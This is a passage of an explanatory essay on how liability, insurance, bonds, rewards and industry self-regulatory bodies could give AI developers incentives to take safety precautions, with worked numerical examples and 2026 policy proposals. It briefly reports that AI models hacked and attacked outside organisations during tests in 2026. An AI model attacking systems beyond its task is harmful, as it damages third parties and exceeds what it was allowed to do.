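Courts can make negligence easier to prove by shifting part of the burden of proof to the firm. A developer that has to prove it was careful has a reason to keep records of its tests, whereas it benefits from having no records if victims have to prove it was careless. An EU directive adopted in 2024 lets courts presume that a product was defective if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

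Ramakrishnan proposes a more limited change for AI. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong by a person, victims could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The organisations that AI models hacked during tests in 2026 could probably have used such a rule. The rule would help less if an attacker had consulted several chatbots and nobody could show which one made the difference, because victims would still have to prove causation.

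### What liability delivered at Bhopal

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant. A Union Carbide team had warned of serious hazards there in 1982, but the state's regulators had not made the plant safe.

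The Indian government took over the victims' claims and sued in the United States. In 1986 a New York judge sent the case to India, where the government sought about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, before any trial, the Indian Supreme Court ordered a settlement of $470 million, about 14% of the claim. More than 570,000 people eventually received awards, so the settlement came to about $820 per person before interest.

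Union Carbide had the assets to pay much more, but the settlement was low because it was difficult to sue a foreign parent company and to prove hundreds of thousands of injuries in overloaded courts. A company that estimated the yearly chance of such a leak at 1% would have expected to pay $4.7 million a year under this settlement, compared with $33 million if India had recovered its whole claim.

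A stricter legal rule did not solve the problem. In 1986, the same court had ruled in another case that hazardous industries must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every care. In 1991, India also required firms that handle hazardous substances to buy liability insurance. Under that law, victims could be paid without proving fault, but the payment for a death was only 25,000 rupees, about $1,000 at the time. Victims who wanted more still had to sue in the same courts.

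Liability depends less on regulators and more on courts than inspection does. In a weak state, both may be unreliable. People there who are harmed by an American AI model could also face a dispute over where to sue.

### When insurers reduce risk

A government can deal with judgment-proof firms by making them buy insurance. Suppose the developer with $10 billion has to insure against the full $100 billion, and the insurer charges the expected loss. The premium is $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The developer now saves $50 million by spending $30 million, so it takes the precaution.

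But if the insurer cannot tell whether the precaution is in place, it charges the same premium either way. The developer has then passed the whole loss to the insurer and gains nothing from being careful, whereas without insurance it would have gained $5 million. To limit this moral hazard, the insurer can make the developer pay part of any loss, or refuse a claim if the developer broke the terms of its policy.

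Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only if something already makes firms too careless. For example, they may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, expect a government rescue, be overconfident or be racing for market share. Insurance adds less for small risks and for products that hurt their own customers, because those customers can take their business elsewhere. It can help most with catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the firm's customers.

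Insurers must then reduce losses enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create. Trout cites insurers that enforced safety codes, audited their clients and paid for safety research. Others charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply only on paper and hide information. Whether insurers help depends on the type of client, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market.

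Trout recommends that frontier AI developers be required to carry insurance for catastrophes only, from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its clients). A monopoly insurer could not lose clients to a more lenient rival, and it would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. Trout would not let a developer insure itself through a subsidiary, because the loss would then stay with the developer.

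A mutual owned by a few developers would let them set their own safety standards, and ten developers with $10 billion each could together barely cover one $100 billion disaster. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such insurance. The argument rests on theory and on experience in other industries, because nobody has yet tested compulsory insurance on AI developers.

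### AI insurance in 2026

Most insurers that cover AI risks have not set a price for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that most cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning that older policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes happen not to exclude them. A careless company may therefore pay the same premium as a careful one. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risks adequately, but only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

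Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and others offer cover specifically for it, though the terms are inconsistent. Trout and colleagues think that large companies could buy billions of dollars of such cover by 2030 if insurers shared data and agreed on standards. Even that would be far less than the $60 billion that the developer above would need to have at stake before it took its precaution.

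Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, which are a poor guide to the risks of AI agents. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims came from much weaker systems. They suggest using test results instead, but insurers would then face the same problems as regulators that base licences on tests.

Many losses may also occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. But Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. If the three have equal shares, a fault in one company's model could cause losses at about 270 of the businesses and cost the insurer $2.7 billion.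 Trout and colleagues therefore advise ordinary insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now.

Suggested ways to cover catastrophes include a dedicated mutual insurer, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The government would need to charge more for its support as the risk rises, because a free guarantee would weaken developers' incentives to prevent harm, just as the expectation of a rescue does.

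### Money posted in advance

A regulator can also make a firm deposit money or post a bond that it forfeits if it causes harm. This stops the owners from paying themselves the money before the victims sue. But a bond does not strengthen the incentives of a firm that would have lost the same money anyway. For the developer to take the $30 million precaution, the bond would have to raise its potential loss to $60 billion. If tying up money costs the developer 3% a year more than the money earns, a $60 billion bond costs $1.8 billion a year, 18 times the expected harm.

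Bonds therefore suit smaller and more predictable obligations. US mining companies must post bonds to guarantee that they will restore land after surface mining. Some states accepted a company's own promise instead of cash or outside backing, and several of the largest coal producers then went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI regulator could use a deposit to make sure it collects fines, as the Gujarat Pollution Control Board did in Surat.

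### Punitive damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a model caused an accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had taken.

In the example, the developer could not pay $90 billion of the $100 billion in harm, so it ignores an expected loss of $90 million a year. Suppose it also has a 5% yearly chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. Punitive damages of

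$90 million / 0.05 = $1.8 billion

for each such accident would bring the developer's expected payments up to the full $100 million. If the precaution halves both risks, the developer saves $50 million and takes it.

The precaution has to affect both risks. If it prevented only the catastrophe, the developer would still save just $5 million. If a different precaution prevented only the small accidents, the developer would spend too much on it. Weil would adjust the damages according to how closely the two risks are correlated, but a court would find that hard to estimate. The small accidents also have to be fairly common. If their yearly chance were 0.5%, the damages would have to be $18 billion, more than the developer has.

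American courts would resist such awards. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. If the accident caused $20 million of damage, Weil's award of $1.8 billion would be 90 times the compensation. A developer that expected such a large penalty would also have a strong reason to hide a near miss, so courts might have to reserve the largest awards for accidents that the developer had concealed.

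### Sharing losses across the industry

Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed in 2025 that the other frontier developers pay the damages that the responsible one cannot. Suppose there are ten developers with at least $10 billion each. If one causes $100 billion of harm, it pays $10 billion and so does each of the other nine. If one developer has a 0.1% risk of causing that harm, a precaution that halves the risk reduces each developer's expected losses by $5 million. The total reduction is $50 million, so the ten would gain by jointly paying $30 million for the precaution.

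The responsible developer's own incentive is still only $5 million, so the scheme depends on its competitors. They have to find out what precautions the developer takes and agree on who pays, although each would rather leave the cost to the others. The competitors have more expertise than a regulator, but a developer would not want them examining its models. A careful newcomer might also stay out of the market to avoid paying for a careless rival.

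The American nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. Each plant buys about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. The law limits the industry's liability to the total, about $16 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies also set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. They had a reason to do so beyond their shared liability, because another accident might have closed the whole industry.

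### Which firm should bear the duty

Many AI products involve more than one company. A medical software company might adapt another company's general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. The software company knows how doctors will use the product, while the model's developer knows more about the model's faults. A rule that applies to only one of them can change what the other does.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study minimum safety standards in a model of two such companies. The developer moves first, and the software company then improves the product and sells it. In a version of their basic example, each point of safety brings in $1 million of revenue, which the companies share equally. Adding x points costs either company (x²/100) million dollars.

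| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Software company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit from safety | Software company's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| 40 for the finished product only | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| 50 for the model and 100 for the finished product | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |

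A standard of 40 lowers the product's safety score from 50 to 40. The developer stops spending on safety because it knows that the software company must reach 40 to sell anything, and the software company does only what the law requires. In this example, any standard between 37.5 and 50 that applies only to the finished product makes it less safe. A higher standard raises safety, but only the software company spends on it.

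When standards apply to both companies, each can invest knowing that the other has to contribute. Both earn more than they would without regulation. Neither could have relied on a promise from the other, because the software company would have gained by contributing less once the developer had invested.

The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would invest in safety without regulation, and a standard could not make the product less safe. The model also assumes that regulators can measure safety and enforce the standard. Laufer explains in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model does not show whether to use liability, audits or taxes.

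Liability could create a similar problem if only the software company had to pay. A developer with more bargaining power could also make customers such as the software company promise to cover any damages the developer owed. If the software company had only $5 million in assets, such a contract would move the risk to a firm that could not pay. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model bill that would void these contracts. Its companion bill on product liability would let victims sue developers, distributors and the companies that deploy AI together, with each one's share of liability based on its contribution to the harm.

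The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in 2025, takes the developer's ability to pay into account. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a company that deploys an AI system could ask to be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer was solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction, unless the deploying company was itself at fault. A small business would be less likely to face a lawsuit over a fault in the model, and victims would still be able to collect from the developer.

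### Liability in AI bills

California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) notes that the main state bills of the following year omitted liability and focused on transparency.

Liability has since returned in several federal proposals. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would let victims sue developers for negligence or under strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan drafted a bill in October to make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' AI agents.

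The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That description fits the break-ins of 2026, in which models attacked organisations that had no contract with the developer, but it does not clearly cover a criminal who uses a model to write malicious software when the model works as intended. The bill also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues criticise the 18-month delay before most of its measures would start.

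Other bills would reduce liability. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 would protect developers from lawsuits over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that published the reports and was merely careless would owe nothing for a $100 billion disaster, so even the $5 million incentive in the earlier example would disappear. Ball's scheme would also protect developers from some lawsuits, but only if they submitted to outside audits.

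The case against broad liability is stronger for misuse than for a model's own actions. A developer cannot charge for all the good its model does, particularly if it publishes the weights for free. If it had to pay for every crime people committed with the model, it might withdraw the model even if it did much more good than harm. It would be more likely to keep the model available if it had to pay only when it failed to take reasonable precautions against misuse.

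Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because victims could use the results in court. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found a similar problem in cybersecurity. In their interviews, they learned that lawyers often take charge of the investigation after a data breach and advise against a written report, so that nobody can use one in a lawsuit. Insurers and other firms then learn less about how to prevent future breaches.

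Strict liability only partly reduces this problem. Victims no longer need to prove carelessness, but a damaging report can still help them prove causation or win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their risks properly. Courts could support them by treating a failure to run a required test as proof of carelessness, so that a developer could not improve its legal position by skipping the test.

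## Rewards and the value of good standing

A court cannot take more from a firm than the firm owns. But a regulator can pay firms that comply, or give them something valuable, such as a licence or a place on a list of approved suppliers, and withdraw it if they cheat. Either method can influence a firm that could not pay a fine.

### Paying firms to comply

Fines could not deter the factory owner with $8 million in assets, who would gain $1 million a year by switching off the filter. Suppose the regulator still inspects only 2% of plants, but pays $50 million to every plant that passes. The reward is worth $1 million on average to an owner who runs the filter and nothing to one who doesn't. That is enough to keep the filter on, even if the owner has no assets.

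A reward needs a signal just as a fine does. If a is the chance that a complying firm earns the reward and b is the chance that a cheating firm does, a reward of R works when

(a − b) × R ≥ g,

where g is again the gain from cheating. If half of the cheating plants also passed their inspections, the reward would have to double to $100 million. If they all passed, no reward would make any difference.

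For 1,000 complying plants, the $50 million rewards would cost about $1 billion a year. Adding an $8 million fine for plants that fail would let the regulator cut the reward to $42 million, because failing an inspection would still leave the owner $50 million worse off than passing it. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in the journal version of Wagner and Knoepfle's *Relational Enforcement*, note that a regulator that could commit to random inspections and offer unlimited rewards could avoid almost all its inspection costs. But large rewards make that commitment harder to keep, because skipping a visit to an honest plant would save the regulator the $50 million reward as well as the cost of the visit.

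Governments also pay for things firms would have done anyway, as São Paulo did when it rewarded shoppers for receipts. Suppose an AI developer spends $500 million a year on safety research, and a 20% tax credit would raise this to $550 million. A credit on all the spending would cost the government $110 million, or $2.20 for each extra dollar of research. A credit only on spending above the existing $500 million would cost $10 million and give the developer the same reason to spend more. But a developer that expected such a credit could cut its research beforehand to lower its baseline.

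Some firms will collect the reward without changing anything that matters. If officials cannot tell safety research from other work, a developer can relabel $100 million of ordinary research and earn $20 million.

### What a firm loses when it loses its standing

Good standing is like a reward that a firm receives every year until the regulator catches it cheating. Let v be its yearly value, p the chance that the regulator discovers a violation, and d the weight that the firm gives to next year compared with this one. A firm that loses its standing for good loses dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). It therefore complies if its one-time gain from cheating satisfies

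g ≤ p × d × v / (1 − d).

Suppose good standing is worth $2 million a year and the regulator discovers 20% of violations. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 complies if it would gain no more than $3.6 million by cheating. With a discount factor of 0.5, the limit is only $400,000. Even if the regulator discovered every violation, the limit for the second firm would rise only to $2 million.

The weight d depends on the firm's patience and on whether it expects to be in business next year. A developer that sees a 50% chance of failing or falling hopelessly behind has a d of at most 0.5. A race also increases the gain from cheating, because skipping a month of tests may win customers permanently. The firms under the most competitive pressure therefore have the least reason to protect their standing.

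*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) gives examples of this competitive pressure. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI shortened its pre-release safety testing.

A regulator could withdraw good standing sooner, but acting within a month instead of a year would raise the limit for the firm with a d of 0.5 only from $400,000 to about $560,000. Taking a deposit would help more, because the firm would lose the money immediately. Slowing all competitors together, as OpenAI's perplexity proposal would, could raise d.

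### A regulator that has to keep inspecting

The condition above takes the chance of discovery as given. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the regulator has to keep visiting to show that it is still vigilant, and how often it must visit depends on how much the firm has to lose.

Suppose careful operation costs a firm $1 million a year. About once a year something happens, such as a part wearing out, that determines whether the plant complies from then on. A careful firm then has an 80% chance of complying and a careless one has none. The firm must have more to lose than

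c(r + λ) / (αλr),

where c is the cost of care, r is the yearly discount rate, λ is how often such events happen and α is the 80%. With a discount rate of 10%, this comes to $13.75 million. Below that, the firm would not take care even if the regulator could see everything. Above it, the model gives these intervals:

| Most the firm can lose | Time between inspections |
|---|---|
| $15 million | About 5 months |
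| $20 million | About 15 months |
| $30 million | About 2 years |

A valuable licence can replace many inspections, but only if compliance changes slowly. If the deciding events happened every month instead of every year, the regulator would have to visit the firm with $30 million at stake about every three months. AI developers can change a model or its safeguards within days, so a regulator would need almost constant access.

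In the same example, a regulator that could commit to random visits would need only one every 12 years on average. With fixed dates, a firm that stops complying just after a visit has time to recover before the next, but a random visit could come at any moment.

Firms would not notice if the regulator skipped some of its random visits, but Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make its schedule believable. One agency can choose the dates while another pays for the visits, as in German banking supervision, so that the first saves no money by skipping a visit. A regulator with many firms can also inspect a fixed share of them and publish the results. A regulator with only ten AI developers could hold a public draw each month and publish a report on the developer it drew.

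### When an industry polices itself

Firms in the same industry often know more about each other than a regulator does, and a scandal at one can hurt them all. They may therefore set up a body that writes rules, inspects its members and expels those that cheat.

*Allocating lawmaking powers* (Grajzl and Murrell, 2007) compares regulation by industry bodies with regulation by government. Nobody knows exactly how a new law will work, so someone has to adjust the rules later. An industry body can do this more easily, but it will favour the industry. The model also includes bargaining between the two sides, but a simpler version shows the trade-off. Suppose the best strictness for society is 10 and a new law achieves only 4. A slow government agency closes half the gap and reaches 7. A more flexible industry body closes 80% of the gap to its own ideal. It does better than the agency if that ideal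 is 9, because it reaches 8, but worse if the ideal is 5, because it reaches only 4.8.

Self-regulation is most useful when the effects of a law are uncertain and the industry wants roughly what the public wants. This makes it well suited to the technical details of AI testing, which change quickly. It is less suitable for deciding how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, because most of the victims would be people outside the industry.

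Grajzl and Murrell believe that politicians in post-communist countries kept too much regulation in government hands. In Russia, self-regulatory bodies did supervise builders, and construction firms saw them as stricter than state regulators, whom the firms could bribe. This is plausible because a bribe that lets a careless builder stay in the market hurts the self-regulatory body's other members, so they have a reason to object.

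But the builders' opinions do not show that their buildings became safer. Strict entry rules can also protect existing firms from competition. Grajzl and Murrell cite Leland, who found that self-regulating professions set their standards too high, and Shaked and Sutton, who found that such professions become too small.

Firms also often set up an industry body because they face the threat of a law. Suppose a law would cost an industry $100 million, and self-regulation would cost it $30 million but cut the chance of that law from 50% to 10%. Self-regulation would then reduce the expected cost of the law by $40 million, which is more than the industry would spend on it. If self-regulation instead cut the chance from 20% to 5%, the reduction would be only $15 million, and self-regulation would not be worth its cost. A government that publicly rules out legislation may therefore weaken voluntary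 rules.

The threat of expulsion also depends on state power, because an expelled firm can go on selling unless the state requires membership to operate. The American nuclear industry's inspection institute works alongside a strict federal regulator, so its record is weak evidence of how self-regulation would work without a capable state.

### Catalytic regulation

In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) proposes using rewards to make AI safer while mandates have little political support in the United States.

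| Reward | Proposal for AI | Precedent | What officials would have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | A credit for research on safety | The Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised treatments for rare diseases | Whether the money went to safety |
| Customer credit | For example, 10% off the price of certified AI services | Credits for energy-efficient appliances | Whether certified models are safer |
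| Procurement | Priority for federal contracts, faster security clearance and access to government data | Operation Warp Speed, which supported Covid vaccines | Which developers lead on safety |
| Prestige | A presidential medal for about three organisations a year, and a public leaderboard | The Baldrige award for quality | Which achievements matter most |

The purpose of a credit would be to change what AI companies spend their money on. Arbel does not think they are short of it. According to Arbel, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%. Even a credit that is small compared with the company's budget could affect the next such decision.

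Drug regulators already tested whether each new treatment worked, so the government could see what it was getting for the orphan drug credit. AI safety lacks this advantage. Arbel acknowledges that many safety benchmarks mostly track a model's general ability, and calls the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research the most serious objection. He would require audits, and argues that developers have no need to divert modest subsidies to capability research because they already fund it so heavily. But a developer can profit without diverting anything, by relabelling work it would have done anyway and claiming the subsidy for it.

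Arbel also says that prestige is hard to fake. That depends on the leaderboard. One built on benchmarks that track general ability would honour the developers with the most capable models. The evidence from earlier awards is encouraging but weak. A study for the agency that runs the Baldrige award estimated that its benefits were about 820 times its cost. Workplaces in a US programme that recognises good safety records have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average, but safer workplaces are more likely to apply and qualify.

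Procurement has the clearest link to good standing. If a federal contract brings a developer $200 million in profit a year and officials discover 20% of violations, a developer with a discount factor (d) of 0.9 would cheat only if it gained more than $360 million. With a d of 0.5, the threshold falls to $40 million. The developer must also believe that it will keep the contract if it behaves well. If officials drop suppliers over unrelated political disputes, good conduct is worth less.

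### When subsidies make models safer

Who receives a subsidy matters because AI products often pass through several companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies one AI model to several competing businesses. Both the developer and the businesses can pay for extra safety training. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, and each adds to the developer's safety training until more is no longer worth the price.

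Suppose the developer provides 12 units of safety and each business adds 8, for a total of 20. If a subsidy leads the developer to provide 16, the businesses add only 4 and the total stays at 20. A subsidy to the businesses makes their training cheaper, so they aim for a higher total, perhaps 25. The developer may cut back to 8, but each business then adds 17 to reach 25.

The result reverses if the developer does so much safety training that the businesses add none. If the developer provides 30 units and the businesses would have been content with 20, a small subsidy to the businesses doesn't change the total, while a subsidy to the developer raises it. A government would therefore need to know whether businesses still do their own safety training.

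Higher fines for accidents would also increase safety in Tsoy's model, without using public money. But fines reduce profits and could slow the adoption of AI, whereas subsidies raise profits. The businesses would gain if they jointly paid the developer to do more on safety, but they negotiate fees separately, which prevents this. A government could instead tax the businesses to fund a subsidy for the developer.

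Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot. He also assumes perfect enforcement of safety rules. His results are therefore more useful for everyday AI products than for the rare disasters that most frontier AI laws target.

### A self-regulatory body for AI

Thomas proposes a compulsory industry body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises more than 3,000 American securities brokers, who must belong to it to trade. Its members fund its $1.3 billion budget. It can fine them, suspend them or ban them for life, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules.

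For AI, Congress would create a similar federal agency and require every large frontier developer to join the industry body. Developers would sit on the body's board with independent directors, and the developers' staff could help write technical rules. Minor changes to the rules, such as a new benchmark, could take effect immediately, but the agency could reverse them. If a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. If the developer did not complete them, the body could suspend the model.

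Compulsory membership would make good standing worth the developer's whole business in the United States. It would also keep developers from falling behind merely because they followed the rules. But the reward for secretly breaking the rules could grow, because a developer that skipped a month of tests would gain a month on rivals that ran them. The body would therefore still need good inspectors.

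Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a similar proposal in July 2026. He expects companies to volunteer for testing because they will value the "frontier" label as a mark of prestige, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. The Trump administration considered an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

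李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies now plan to create this authority and hope to launch it by early 2027.

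| | Thomas's proposal | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Every large frontier developer | Volunteers at first, later every frontier developer selling in the US | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with wider membership undecided |
| What does the government do? | Approves the rules and can overrule the body | Backs the body | Nothing |
| What happens to a developer that refuses? | Fines, suspension of a model or a ban | Later, no US release for a model that has not passed | Not yet decided |

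Without a law, the planned authority may struggle to bind companies that object. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg has rejected coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* adds that even an industry-run body would need a law to protect it from accusations of collusion.

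Meta has signed a separate, voluntary accord with the White House, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to aim for a review by independent board members a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company will hire its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

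Critics fear that the largest companies would capture an industry body and write rules to suit themselves. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for such bodies but argues from financial history that they cannot replace public oversight.

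Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least make them argue for their rules in public. Independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency with the final say would limit their power. He also thinks the rules would do little to keep out newcomers, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. That answer is less convincing for companies like Cohere and developers of open models if the body also sets the threshold for which models need testing.

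The reply also depends on the agency. If its officials cannot check a developer's tests themselves, they will struggle to spot a rule that mainly protects the developers who wrote it. Thomas argues that the agency could watch a dozen members more easily than thousands of brokers. But a small membership makes a ban, the harshest penalty, less believable. FINRA can ban one broker without disturbing the market, whereas banning a leading AI developer would cut off millions of users and perhaps parts of the government. Developers would have more reason to fear that the body would suspend a single new model, because it could do so before anyone depended on that model.
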